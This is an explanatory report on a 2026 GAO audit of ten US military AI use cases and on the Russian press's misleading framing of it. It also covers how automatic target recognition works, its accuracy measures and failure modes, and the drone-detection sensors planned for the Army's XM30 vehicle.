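# The ten US military AI projects described in a 2026 congressional audit

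## What is the document, and who wrote it?

On 26 November 2026 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that the US military plans to put artificial intelligence (AI) into armored vehicles, naval drones and other combat systems. The story is headlined *Пентагон хочет внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны* ("The Pentagon wants to introduce AI into armored vehicles and naval drones"). The Pentagon is the everyday name of the US Department of Defense (DOD), which the current administration calls the Department of War. Anyone who read only the headline would think the story was news of a Pentagon plan.

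The agency's source was a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, not a Pentagon one, on ten AI projects in the US armed forces and intelligence services. The GAO audits federal agencies for Congress, and the reporters credited it in the first sentence of their story. They described seven of the ten projects, including sensors that help an infantry vehicle spot enemy drones and software that tells disguised weapons in orbit from ordinary space debris.

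### An audit for Congress

GAO is part of the legislative branch (GAO, 2026), and its staff do not answer to the Secretary of Defense. Its auditors question officials, publish their findings and recommend changes, but they cannot compel anyone to make those changes. In a 2024 letter, GAO wrote that the Pentagon had carried out 19 of 89 open priority recommendations since June 2023.

Pentagon officials comment on drafts of GAO's reports and review them for sensitive material before publication, so the public description of a military project may reflect their input as well as the auditors'. According to the same letter, between mid-May and mid-November 2023 the officials missed the deadline for 55 percent of their comments and almost 70 percent of their sensitivity reviews.

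The report that best fits the Russian story is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (GAO-27-107837), dated 14 October 2026. The Senate requested it in Senate Report 118-188, which accompanied a bill for the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. A provision on pages 76 and 77 is for GAO to review how the Pentagon implements and oversees its guidance on "responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, trustworthy and lawful.

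GAO said it did the review because adversaries are investing heavily in military AI, the Pentagon now wants to move fast, and troops will adopt the technology quickly only if they can trust it. GAO did not argue that the Pentagon should slow down.

### Is it the same report?

RIA Novosti gave no title, number or date for the report its journalists had read. GAO has published on the Pentagon's AI before (GAO-27-107837 refers to GAO's earlier recommendations on similar issues), so identifying the report as GAO-27-107837 needs some justification.

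The Russian story refers to ten "illustrative" projects. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components (military services, commands or agencies within the department) and asked each about one AI use case. No owner appears twice among the seven projects the Russian story describes, as one would expect if each component supplied a single case.

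The kinds of project match as well. The Russian list includes both of the examples GAO named from its ten. One is automatic target recognition, which is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and labels them by type. The other is agentic AI, which is software that carries out a task in several steps using tools and data sources. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), from the American public broadcaster NPR, describes ten weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions, among other tasks, a summary that would also fit the Russian story.

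*五角大楼希望将人工智能引入到装甲装备和海上无人艇当中* (2026), a Chinese version from RIA Novosti's sister agency Sputnik, adds that GAO found some of the systems were still in development. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, similarly told NPR that some of the projects were at early stages.

XM30, the Army vehicle in the Russian story, and CHAOS, a Special Operations Command system, are names distinctive enough to confirm the match, but neither NPR nor EconoTimes mentions them. GAO describes its ten cases in Appendix I of GAO-27-107837. Unless the two names appear there, the match remains an inference. It is a strong one, because GAO is unlikely to have issued a second report on ten military AI cases of the same kinds in the same season.

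### What the headlines changed

If the match holds, the report was six weeks old when the Russian agency's story appeared on 26 November, and there was no new development behind the story. The American press had already covered the report. The defense press did so on 21 October in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which led with unfilled posts in the office that oversees responsible AI. NPR followed on 23 October and EconoTimes a day later.

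GAO set out to learn whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance, and its two recommendations to the department concern a council's charter and an office's staffing. GAO used the ten projects as test cases and was not proposing purchases such as sensors for the XM30. The Pentagon states its ambitions for AI in a separate strategy, issued by Secretary Pete Hegseth in January 2026, which calls for an "AI first" fighting force. GAO discusses that strategy as part of the background.

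This doesn't mean that RIA Novosti made the plans up. The projects' owners presumably intend to use what they build, and "the Army plans to equip the XM30" may well be a fair paraphrase of GAO's case summary. The problem is the headline, which presents separate efforts by separate organizations as one thing that "the Pentagon wants".

Retellings took this further within hours. RIA Novosti had written that the report considers ten projects. The summary of *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники* (2026), from the Russian weekly AiF, uses the same Russian verb but says the American military is considering ten projects, which turns an audit sample into a list of options for the military. *Pentagon plans to integrate artificial intelligence into armored vehicles and naval drones* (2026), from the Azerbaijani agency APA, still credits GAO in its summary, but its English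 headline is about Pentagon plans.

Sputnik was more careful about how finished the systems are but less careful about the Marine Corps. In the Russian original, AI agents help Marines make decisions when they have lost contact with their commanders. In the Chinese version, Marines use AI to make tactical decisions without orders from above. Unlike the Russian wording, the Chinese could describe a machine that decides for itself.

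### Ten use cases out of at least 378

GAO uses the term "use case" for what the news stories call a project, meaning a specific scenario in which someone employs AI. A use case can be a sensor on one vehicle or a chat window for analysts, and the number of use cases doesn't measure their cost or importance. GAO cited Maven, a flagship project that dates from 2017, as an example of what AI does in the department. Maven's software detects and identifies objects in images and video, so that commands can locate them and analysts know where to look for unusual activity.

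As of February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases, so the ten that GAO described are less than 3 percent of the known cases. Officials under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who has the main responsibility for AI across the department, had compiled the figure from the data available and were still asking for more. According to EconoTimes, they thought the true total was probably higher.

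The audit covers one AI project from each of ten components, ranging from the Army to Cyber Command, and leaves out any other AI work those components do. GAO cautioned, according to EconoTimes, that ten projects cannot show how far its findings apply across the department. Neither EconoTimes nor NPR reported the criteria by which the components and projects were chosen.

Officials answered the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy. The case summaries were updated after the strategy and reflect information up to March 2026.

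The table lists the ten cases as far as news reports identify them. A large language model (fourth row) is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write.

| | Owner | Purpose | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Army | AI sensors on the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle, to find and track enemy drones | Planned | RIA Novosti |
| 2 | Navy, with partners | Automatic target recognition on uncrewed naval craft | Rolling out, or in development | RIA Novosti; Sputnik |
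| 3 | Special Operations Command | CHAOS, for joint autonomous work by air and sea drones from different makers | In development | RIA Novosti |
| 4 | Cyber Command, with Johns Hopkins University | AI agents for cyber operations, with a single interface built on a large language model | In development | RIA Novosti |
| 5 | Marine Corps | Network of AI agents that help battalions and smaller units make decisions | In testing | RIA Novosti |
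| 6 | Intelligence organizations | Automatic search for military objects in satellite images and video | In use | RIA Novosti |
| 7 | Space Force | Detection of threats in orbit, including disguised weapons | Rolling out, or in use | RIA Novosti; Sputnik |
| 8 | Unidentified | Possibly counter-camouflage work, unless that is row 7 | Unknown | Eisner |
| 9 | Unidentified | Unknown | Unknown | None |
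| 10 | Unidentified | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The stage column may be unreliable. It is based on the verbs two news agencies used, and in rows 2 and 7 they used different verbs for the same project. GAO's summaries also run only to March 2026, so a project "in testing" may have moved to another stage or ended by the time the Russian story appeared.

Row 8 is based on a picture caption. Eisner's NPR story (2026) includes images of three of the surveyed projects, and the caption mentions counter-camouflage in the upper image and target recognition in the lower ones. Counter-camouflage means seeing through an attempt to hide something. The Space Force project looks for weapons that pass as debris, so the two may well be the same project, and this evidence is too weak to count an eighth. The Air Force is not among the seven known owners, but that doesn't justify assigning it one of the empty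 rows.

### Is target recognition the "main priority"?

The Russian story goes beyond description in one sentence, where RIA Novosti wrote that automatic target recognition has become the military's main priority. An hour later, Колиниченко (2026) retold the story for the Russian news site Vesti in *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны*, which said the technology had been "named" as a priority. Sputnik left the claim out.

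GAO writes that its cases "included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, among others". These are examples, and GAO does not rank them. It uses the term "priority areas" for the six areas that a 2021 Pentagon memorandum set out for building and using AI responsibly. GAO also writes that the January 2026 strategy "seeks to prioritize" speed.

The claim still has some basis. The Navy's project has target recognition in its name, and Sputnik also lists it among the functions of CHAOS. Searching satellite images for military objects is much the same task with a different sensor, and the term could be stretched to cover the Army's drone-spotting sensors and the Space Force's search for disguised weapons. Five of the seven known projects involve target recognition under this broad definition, but only two do under a strict one. AI agents are central to two of the seven.

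The technology appears in several of the ten projects, but that doesn't make it a priority, let alone the main one. A military priority should show up in budgets, deadlines or orders, and the Russian story cites none. The ten projects were chosen one per component for a study of oversight, so how often a technology appears among them can't show how the Pentagon weighs it against the other 368 or more projects. Appendix I could contain an explicit ranking, though that would be odd, since the auditors themselves warned against generalizing from the sample. More likely, a journalist saw the same technology several times on a short list and concluded that it was the main priority.

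### The office under audit, and its new name

GAO addressed its two recommendations to the CDAO, an abbreviation that stands for both the officer and the office. The office succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022. The CDAO writes the department's guidance on responsible AI, and the components are supposed to carry it out. The Army, for example, runs the XM30 project, while the CDAO sets out what responsible development should look like.

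Until August 2025, the CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official. That month, as GAO's survey was closing, the department moved the office lower in the hierarchy, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts warned the change could bury the office's work. Andrew Mapes, then the acting principal deputy, told the same outlet that the change let the office move much more quickly. They could both be right, since the office could deliver tools faster but lose some of its standing to tell the armed services how to use them.

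Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the department announced the CDAO's new name on 13 November 2026. The name changed because President Trump had issued an executive order in September telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not mark a technical milestone or change existing AI regulations, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Researchers normally use "artificial superintelligence" only for hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence, and none of the seven known projects is such a system.

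The department said that existing programs would continue without interruption, so GAO's recommendations presumably now fall to the Super Intelligence Office. It has become harder to tell who there would act on them. In late November, Vincent found that the office's redesigned website listed only two leaders, Cameron Stanley and Mapes, while earlier versions had listed more. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven program. When the office was renamed, Stanley, who heads it, said "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes". GAO had published its report on the ten projects a month earlier, and the report's director said some of them were still at an early stage.

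## How does automatic target recognition work, and how reliable is it?

The projects that involve automatic target recognition (ATR) use different sensors to look for different things, but most of the process is the same, and so are its weaknesses.

### From sensor to alert

Suppose a drone flies along a road at night with a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. The camera produces a stream of still images, or frames, which a computer processes as grids of numbers. In the first step, detection, the software searches each grid for possible objects of interest and draws a box around each one. It then classifies the contents of each box by choosing a label, such as "truck" or "tank", from a fixed list.

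Early systems did these jobs in separate stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic design for radar images to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, proposed in 1993. The first stage quickly discarded background that clearly held no target. The second analyzed what was left in more detail and removed natural features that resembled targets. The third classified each remaining target by type. Many of today's detectors do all of this in a single pass.

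Tracking software then links the boxes across frames, so that fifty detections of a truck become one truck heading east. This also removes some mistakes. For example, a warm rock that looks like a truck in only one of eleven frames probably isn't a truck. Tracking doesn't help when the rock looks like a truck in every frame.

Each detection comes with a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 percent chance of a correct label only if the developers have checked that nine in ten detections with that score are correct. That check holds only for the conditions in which they made it.

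Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score below which the software discards a detection. Anything above it appears on an operator's screen as a labeled box or goes straight to another system, which might turn a second camera toward the spot or prepare a fire mission. The US Army often uses the term "aided" target recognition when the software assists a soldier. The recognition software can be identical whether its output goes to a soldier or to another system.

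### Templates and neural networks

In template matching, an older method, engineers store reference images of each target seen from many directions. The software measures how closely each reference image fits the sensor image and labels the target according to the best match, if that match is close enough. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how early Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated on a similar principle, by matching the terrain below them with maps in memory. The method suits terrain because hills stay the same. Tanks are harder to match because they look different when they turn their turrets, carry extra fuel drums or stand half behind a barn, and engineers would need a template for every combination.

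From the 1990s, engineers relied on more general, hand-designed features, such as an object's texture or the pattern of points on it that strongly reflect radar. According to Zhou and colleagues, engineers began using neural networks in the 2010s to learn the features from the images.

A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, often millions. To train one as a detector, people first draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label them. The network processes each image and outputs its own boxes and labels, which are mostly wrong at first. A training program measures how far they are from the human ones and changes the adjustable values slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, the network's boxes mostly match the human ones. Developers then test the network on labeled images that they kept out of the training.

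The network learns to identify a tank from whatever in its training images correlates with the label, which may not be the tank itself. Many radar researchers still use MSTAR, a 1990s US collection of images of military vehicles, and most of its public images come from a single grassy site. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *ATRNet-STAR* that the background correlates with the labels in this collection, so a network can score well partly by recognizing the background.

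Good labeled images are hard to get. Software for detecting an adversary's submarines, an example GAO gave in 2022, needs many labeled images of various submarines, which adversaries do not share. According to *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on thermal target recognition, researchers lack large labeled collections of thermal images because armies keep their own images secret. Even with civilian vehicles, the work is slow. Liu and colleagues took almost two years to build a collection of radar images of 40 vehicle types, with eight people recording the images and 16 labeling and checking them.

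### What the accuracy figures mean

Take an invented example. A detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 20 are targets, and three measures describe how well it does:

- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the detector flags. At 95 percent, it finds 19 of the 20 and misses one.
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags by mistake. At 1 percent, it raises about 100 false alarms over the other 9,980 objects.
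- Precision is the share of its alerts that are right. Here 19 out of about 119 alerts are right, or about 16 percent.

TP is the number of targets the system flags, FN is the number of targets it misses, FP is the number of false alarms, and TN is the number of non-targets it correctly ignores. Sensitivity is TP / (TP + FN), the false alarm rate is FP / (FP + TN), and precision is TP / (TP + FP).

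An operator should expect about five out of six of this detector's alerts to be wrong. A supplier could still truthfully advertise the detector as 99 percent accurate, because accuracy counts every correct decision, including the 9,880 times the software correctly ignored a non-target. Software that never raised an alert would be even more accurate, at 99.8 percent.

Precision is low here because targets are rare. If 2,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, the same detector would raise 1,900 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 96 percent of its alerts would be correct. Over a town with no targets, every alert would be false. A precision figure therefore means little unless readers also know where it was measured.

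Moving the threshold also changes the other two measures. The middle row of this table shows the detector from the example, and the other rows show how it might perform with a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Targets found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 5% | 20 of 20 | About 500 | 4% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 19 of 20 | About 100 | 16% |
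| High | 80% | 0.1% | 16 of 20 | About 10 | 62% |

Raising the threshold from the middle to the high setting removes about 90 false alarms but makes the system miss three more targets. Which setting is better depends on how the crew uses the alerts. A ship's crew watching for incoming missiles may prefer hundreds of false alarms to one miss, whereas a crew that fires on the strength of an alert should want very few false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold decides which mistakes to accept before the operator sees any alerts.

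In real images, any patch of ground could count as a non-target, so there is no obvious number of non-targets to divide by. Researchers often report average precision instead, a score from 0 to 100 that summarizes precision across different levels of sensitivity. It is useful for comparing detectors, but a score of 50 doesn't mean the detector finds half the vehicles.

### What happens in unfamiliar conditions

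All of these figures can change when the detector is used somewhere new. Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology measured this effect for synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image and works at night and in nearly all weather. They flew the radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings and collected 194,324 images. They then tested ten methods of classifying the images, first on test images that resembled the training images and then with one condition changed at a time.

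| What differed from the training images | Accuracy of the best method |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarization of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Steeper view from above | 43.1% |
| Surroundings (city, factory or woodland instead of open ground) | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 29.0% |

The method that was 96.4 percent accurate in familiar conditions was only 19.5 percent accurate in the new surroundings. In woodland, its accuracy was 2.7 percent, about the same as guessing randomly among 40 types.

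The networks in the harder tests also had fewer training images, about 20,000 instead of 68,000 for the test in new surroundings. That can't explain most of the drop, because the same method scored 85.2 percent on 50 vehicle types in another test under familiar conditions after training on only about 18,000 images. But a military system with a shorter list of labels might lose less accuracy, since choosing among 40 types, some of them similar small cars, is harder than telling a tank from a truck.

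Even on a simpler task, a detector for thermal images performed worse on unfamiliar data. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch institute TNO, tested a detector that only had to find vehicles of any type in drone images. The detector was trained on three collections of images and had an average precision of 63.3 on test images from those collections. Its average precision was 50.8 on a new collection with a similar viewpoint and 25.6 on another that a drone had recorded from only 5 to 20 meters up.

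The TNO team then added real thermal images from the new settings to the training, and the two lower scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. For the low-flying drone, this took just over a thousand images. The drone's images were evidently harder to begin with, but unfamiliarity alone had halved the detector's score. The team could recover part of the loss without real thermal images by using an image generator to turn color photographs of the new setting into imitation thermal ones. Real thermal images worked better, but an army can train on them only for places and equipment it has already recorded.

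The causes are partly physical. A thermal image of the same truck changes with the weather, the time of day and whether the engine has been running. In radar images, a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Weather can also degrade the image. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested detectors on thermal images altered with digital effects. The version that did best on clean images scored 82.2 on them, but 54.1 when the images were blurred to look out of focus and 13.9 when snow was added. Digital snow is a crude imitation of real snow, so these results give little indication of how much performance would drop in an actual snowstorm.

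In war, an enemy will try to make the software fail. Decoys are built to be mislabeled, and Zhou and colleagues also list camouflage, electronic jamming and small, deliberate alterations to an image among the things that can mislead radar recognition. A new enemy vehicle can also cause errors, because a network with 40 labels will tend to give it one of them unless the developers have included an "unknown" option.

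This matters more because the software does not reliably give a warning when its accuracy falls. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that when echoes from the sea changed, a detector could still assign high confidence scores to wrong answers. Comparing the overall pattern of the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data gave better estimates of the true error rate than the confidence scores did.

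Another approach is to flag images that look unlike the training data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this on radar images of vehicles. The method flagged most of the images in a set where the classifier still performed well, and fewer in a set where it performed worse. The paper concluded that the flags were a poor guide to whether the classifier would still work.

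A threshold can go wrong in the same way. Engineers call the balance of misses and false alarms at a given threshold the detector's operating point. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser sensors for cars, explains how the operating point can change even when the threshold doesn't. All the scores may shift up or down, so that a different share of detections passes the threshold. The scores of right and wrong detections may also overlap more, so that no threshold separates them well. If a crew chose the threshold in the middle row of the invented table, a change of weather could leave it with the misses and false alarms of the top row, or with a worse combination that the table doesn't contain.

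Public accounts of the Army's own trials provide less evidence of reliability. In an exercise named Ivy Sting 2, soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division spent a week training AI models to recognize vehicle hulks on a firing range as tanks. ExecutiveGov reported that the division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, thought the software did well on single targets and wanted future tests with several at once. This was his impression rather than a measured result. The models had also just been trained on the same hulks they had to find, so the test conditions closely matched their training.

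Better measurements may be slow to arrive. The Pentagon's research and engineering office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems. GAO warned in June 2026 that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace the independent office that tests them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

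### A correct label does not make a lawful target

Even if the detector correctly identifies a tank, an attack on it may be unlawful. That depends, among other things, on how people are using the tank and how much harm the attack would do to civilians nearby.

Ivy Sting 2 illustrates the gap between recognizing a vehicle and knowing whether to attack it. Ellis said that once the software identifies a hulk as a tank, it generates the fire mission. That is the purpose on a firing range, but in a war a burned-out wreck can have much the same outline as a working tank, and so can a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. Trucks are even harder to judge, since the same model can carry shells or flour.

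All the accuracy measures score a detector against labels that people have put on images. Those labels name the type of object but don't indicate whether it is the right target, so a detector with perfect sensitivity and no false alarms could still lead to a missile strike on the wrong place. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 among the errors that militaries have made despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Software that correctly recognized the embassy as a building would not have prevented the bombing.

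An official of the Pentagon's former Joint AI Center told GAO for its 2022 report that if an AI model for precision strikes failed, the military could unintentionally target a civilian. This can also happen when the model works.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets, and argue that an objection to one kind of military AI may not apply to another. A recognition program raises far fewer worries about civilian harm and human control when it helps an analyst count vehicles than when its labels are used to compile a list of targets.

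### Does the software help its operators?

People also struggle with this work. In MilitarySpot's *army soldiers test new sensor capabilities*, an Army researcher named Graybeal cites a large body of research showing that people can't focus on a single task for long before their performance breaks down. Software doesn't get tired, and the Army's goals for recognition software on small drones are to reduce soldiers' fatigue and make their decisions faster and more accurate, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*.

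The best-known figure on workload comes from the Maven Smart System, a decision-support tool that draws on image recognition and many other sources. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of Georgetown University, write that 20 soldiers using it in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. This is strong evidence that software can save labor, although image recognition accounts for only part of the saving. The comparison counts only staff, so it doesn't show how many errors either group made.

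False alarms can use up the time that the software saves. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) measured how well 18 people classified objects as their workload rose. The results roughly fitted a model in which each decision takes 12 seconds, so a person can properly handle about ten in two minutes. At that pace, the 119 alerts in the invented example would take about 24 minutes. If they all arrived within two minutes, the operator would have to guess at or ignore most of them.

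Too many false alarms also make people distrust the software. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which false alarms harmed people's trust and performance more than misses did, although one study found the two about equally harmful when the errors were easy to spot.

The opposite problem is over-trust, which psychologists call automation bias. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert, or to overlook something because no alert appeared. In the invented example, an operator might accept one of the 100 false alarms, or never look at the twentieth target because the software drew no box around it.

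Better software can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more such errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. These errors would be likely if a detector performed well for months and then moved to a front with different terrain and equipment.

Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. The researchers then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst. Participants could change their answer after receiving the advice.

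In the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the answer for themselves, civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials and cadets in 3.9 percent, counting trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model put the rates at 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent, or about one in twelve, for cadets. Kahn and colleagues find this encouraging and suggest that training may explain the cadets' lower rate.

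They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust is more common than over-trust. This figure is less convincing because it seems to include many trials in which people already had the right answer. The study defined following advice as switching to it, and the number of trials in the results is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

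Distrust of an automated system can still have terrible results. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The experiment differed greatly from combat. The cadets answered a survey for a little course credit and judged one aircraft at a time, and the design couldn't measure what people overlook when the software raises no alert. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and in the same post praised AI tools for turning hours of work into seconds. How much a person's final decision protects anyone depends on how much time that person has to check the software's label. It also depends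 on orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if soldiers are ordered to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, mistakes can follow even when no individual operator is biased.

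## What would AI do in the Army's XM30 armored vehicle?

The XM30 is an infantry fighting vehicle, which carries soldiers close to the enemy and supports them with its gun once they climb out. The US Army wants it to replace the Bradley, which entered service in the 1980s. In its two sentences on the AI project, RIA Novosti reported that the Army plans to equip the XM30 with AI sensors that would search for enemy drones and track them in real time so that soldiers can respond faster.

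The detection is meant to protect the vehicle itself. Those two sentences don't suggest that the XM30 would choose a target or fire by itself, and the phrase about soldiers responding faster implies that they would still be the ones to respond. The Russian reporters also didn't mention what kind of sensor the Army has in mind or how far away it should detect a drone.

### Two prototypes and no winner

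Two companies are competing to build the vehicle. The Army chose them in June 2023 and awarded them contracts worth about $1.6 billion in total, according to the U.S. Army's *New Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle prototype contract awarded to two vendors*. General Dynamics Land Systems is offering a design called the Wolf. American Rheinmetall, a subsidiary of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, is offering a version of the Lynx, which Hungary already operates.

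The first Wolf reached Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland on 21 August 2026. On 1 September Rheinmetall (2026) announced the delivery of the first of eight Lynx prototypes, under a contract worth about $764 million. Tegler (2026) reported in *Test Plans Change, Small Distinctions Emerge Between XM30 Bradley Replacement Prototypes* that prototypes were also at Fort Hood in Texas by 12 October.

Trevithick (2026) reported in *Competing Bradley Fighting Vehicle Replacement Prototypes Delivered To The U.S. Army* that, as of September, soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division were due to try both designs in spring 2027, during an exercise at the National Training Center in California. According to Tegler's headline a few weeks later, test plans had changed, so the spring date may no longer hold.

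The choice of a winner could slip too. The Army once planned to pick one design late in fiscal 2027, which ends that September, according to the U.S. Army's *Soldier touchpoint guides XM30 design*. Brig. Gen. Troy Denomy, who oversees the program, now wants to keep both companies competing for as long as the Army can afford it. He said in August that if the exercise produced no clear winner, it might be worth not selecting one then. The Army has talked of fielding the vehicle by fiscal 2029.

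Even if all goes well, few soldiers will ride in an XM30 soon. In the Army's budget documents, Trevithick found plans for at least 108 vehicles through fiscal 2031, equal to about 4 percent of the roughly 2,500 Bradleys in service. The Army expects to use both vehicles for at least a decade, according to Task & Purpose. Defense One's *Army Picks Two Finalists to Replace Bradley* (2023) gives an estimate of $45 billion for the whole program. The Army is far from certain to spend that money, since this is its fourth attempt to replace the Bradley, by Breaking Defense's count.

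### The software is behind

GAO reviewed the XM30 separately from its AI audit. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, reports that the vehicle has 16 critical technologies. Two of them, its high-voltage batteries and a starter motor generator, are immature. GAO doesn't name the other 14 or mention sensors for finding drones. The AI sensors could be among the mature technologies, or the Army may not count them as critical.

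Software looks like the bigger problem. It accounts for $212.3 million, or 13 percent, of the cost of the prototyping effort. As of January 2026, the program estimated that it was 26 to 50 percent of the way to meeting its current software requirements. The online environment where the contractors were supposed to develop their code unexpectedly became unavailable in the summer of 2025. They gained access to a new one that October but kept working mostly in their own, and GAO warned that the software might not be ready in time for testing. Program officials replied that the XM30 was on track.

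The Army is developing the vehicle's basic software along with the prototypes, and "additive" software in a separate effort. The drone sensors rely largely on software to recognize drones, so if that software belongs to the additive part, the first XM30s could arrive without drone detection. But the Army has required a modular design, which should make it easier to fit new sensors and programs later.

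### Why small drones threaten armored vehicles

Designers traditionally put a vehicle's thickest armor at the front, where they expected enemy guns to be. A small drone can fly around that armor and hit the roof, the rear or an open hatch. Its pilot steers by live video and can circle until a weak spot comes into view. The drone costs a tiny fraction of the vehicle's price, so an attacker can afford to lose many for one hit. Trevithick cites an August 2026 *New York Times* report that tanks in Ukraine had become increasingly sidelined, largely because of drones.

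The XM30 also has fewer people to keep watch, with a crew of two compared with the Bradley's three, and it carries up to six passengers. On the Wolf, the commander doubles as the gunner and sits beside the driver, deep in the hull under an uncrewed turret. They see outside through cameras that cover all sides of the vehicle, according to *美军下一代步兵战车方案曝光*, from the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). Geoffrey Norman of General Dynamics said the smaller crew would have to work more efficiently, with the help of intuitive software.

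Norman has a commercial interest in the vehicle, but the difficulty is real. A commander who is aiming the gun at a building can't also search eight video feeds for a speck in the sky. Software that constantly monitors all the feeds would do some of the work of the missing third crew member.

### How sensors find a drone, and how they miss it

Five kinds of sensor can do the job, and each has its own blind spots.

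| Sensor | What it picks up | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The drone's shape and movement | Darkness, fog, dust, or a cluttered background such as trees |
| Infrared | Heat from the motors and battery | Small electric drones give off little heat, and sun-warmed ground can hide it |
| Radar | Radio waves that bounce off the drone | Birds look similar, hills and buildings block the view, and the enemy can detect the radar |
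| Radio receiver | Signals between the drone and its pilot | Drones that fly by themselves or trail a fiber-optic cable may send no signal |
| Microphone | The buzz of the propellers | Wind, gunfire and the vehicle's own noise drown it out |

Cameras have trouble identifying small drones at a distance. Suppose eight cameras cover the full circle, each with a 45-degree view and a picture 4,000 pixels wide. A drone 30 centimeters across would fill less than two pixels at 900 meters. The software might detect movement, but it couldn't tell a drone from a crow. At 100 meters the drone would be about 15 pixels wide, enough for the software to make out a shape, but there would be very little time left to respond.

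With a zoom camera that sees only 2 degrees at a time, the same drone at 900 meters would be about 38 pixels wide. But the camera would need 180 separate views to cover the horizon once, which would take a minute and a half at half a second per view, so it is useful only if another sensor first finds the drone's direction.

Radar can do that in the dark and through most weather, and it measures distance, which a single camera can't do directly. But the returning signal fades with the fourth power of distance, so detection range grows only with the fourth root of how strongly an object reflects radio waves. If a drone reflects one ten-thousandth as much as an aircraft, a radar that can detect the aircraft at 20 kilometers will detect the drone at about 2 kilometers, because the fourth root of 10,000 is 10. A drone flying just above the treetops may stay hidden for longer. Radar software can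 sometimes distinguish drones from birds by the flicker that spinning propellers add to the echo.

Radio receivers and microphones don't reveal the vehicle's position, because they transmit nothing. A receiver may pick up a drone's video signal before any camera could see the drone, but on a crowded battlefield it also picks up friendly drones. Microphones detect drones with a delay because sound travels slowly. The buzz of a drone 900 meters away takes about 2.6 seconds to arrive, and a drone flying at 30 meters per second covers almost 80 meters in that time.

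Engineers can combine the sensors to cover some of these gaps, but they have to choose how many sensors must detect an object before the software raises an alert. If they require two, the software will ignore many birds, but it will also ignore a drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable that the camera detects and the radio receiver doesn't. Requiring only one gives the crew every sensor's false alarms.

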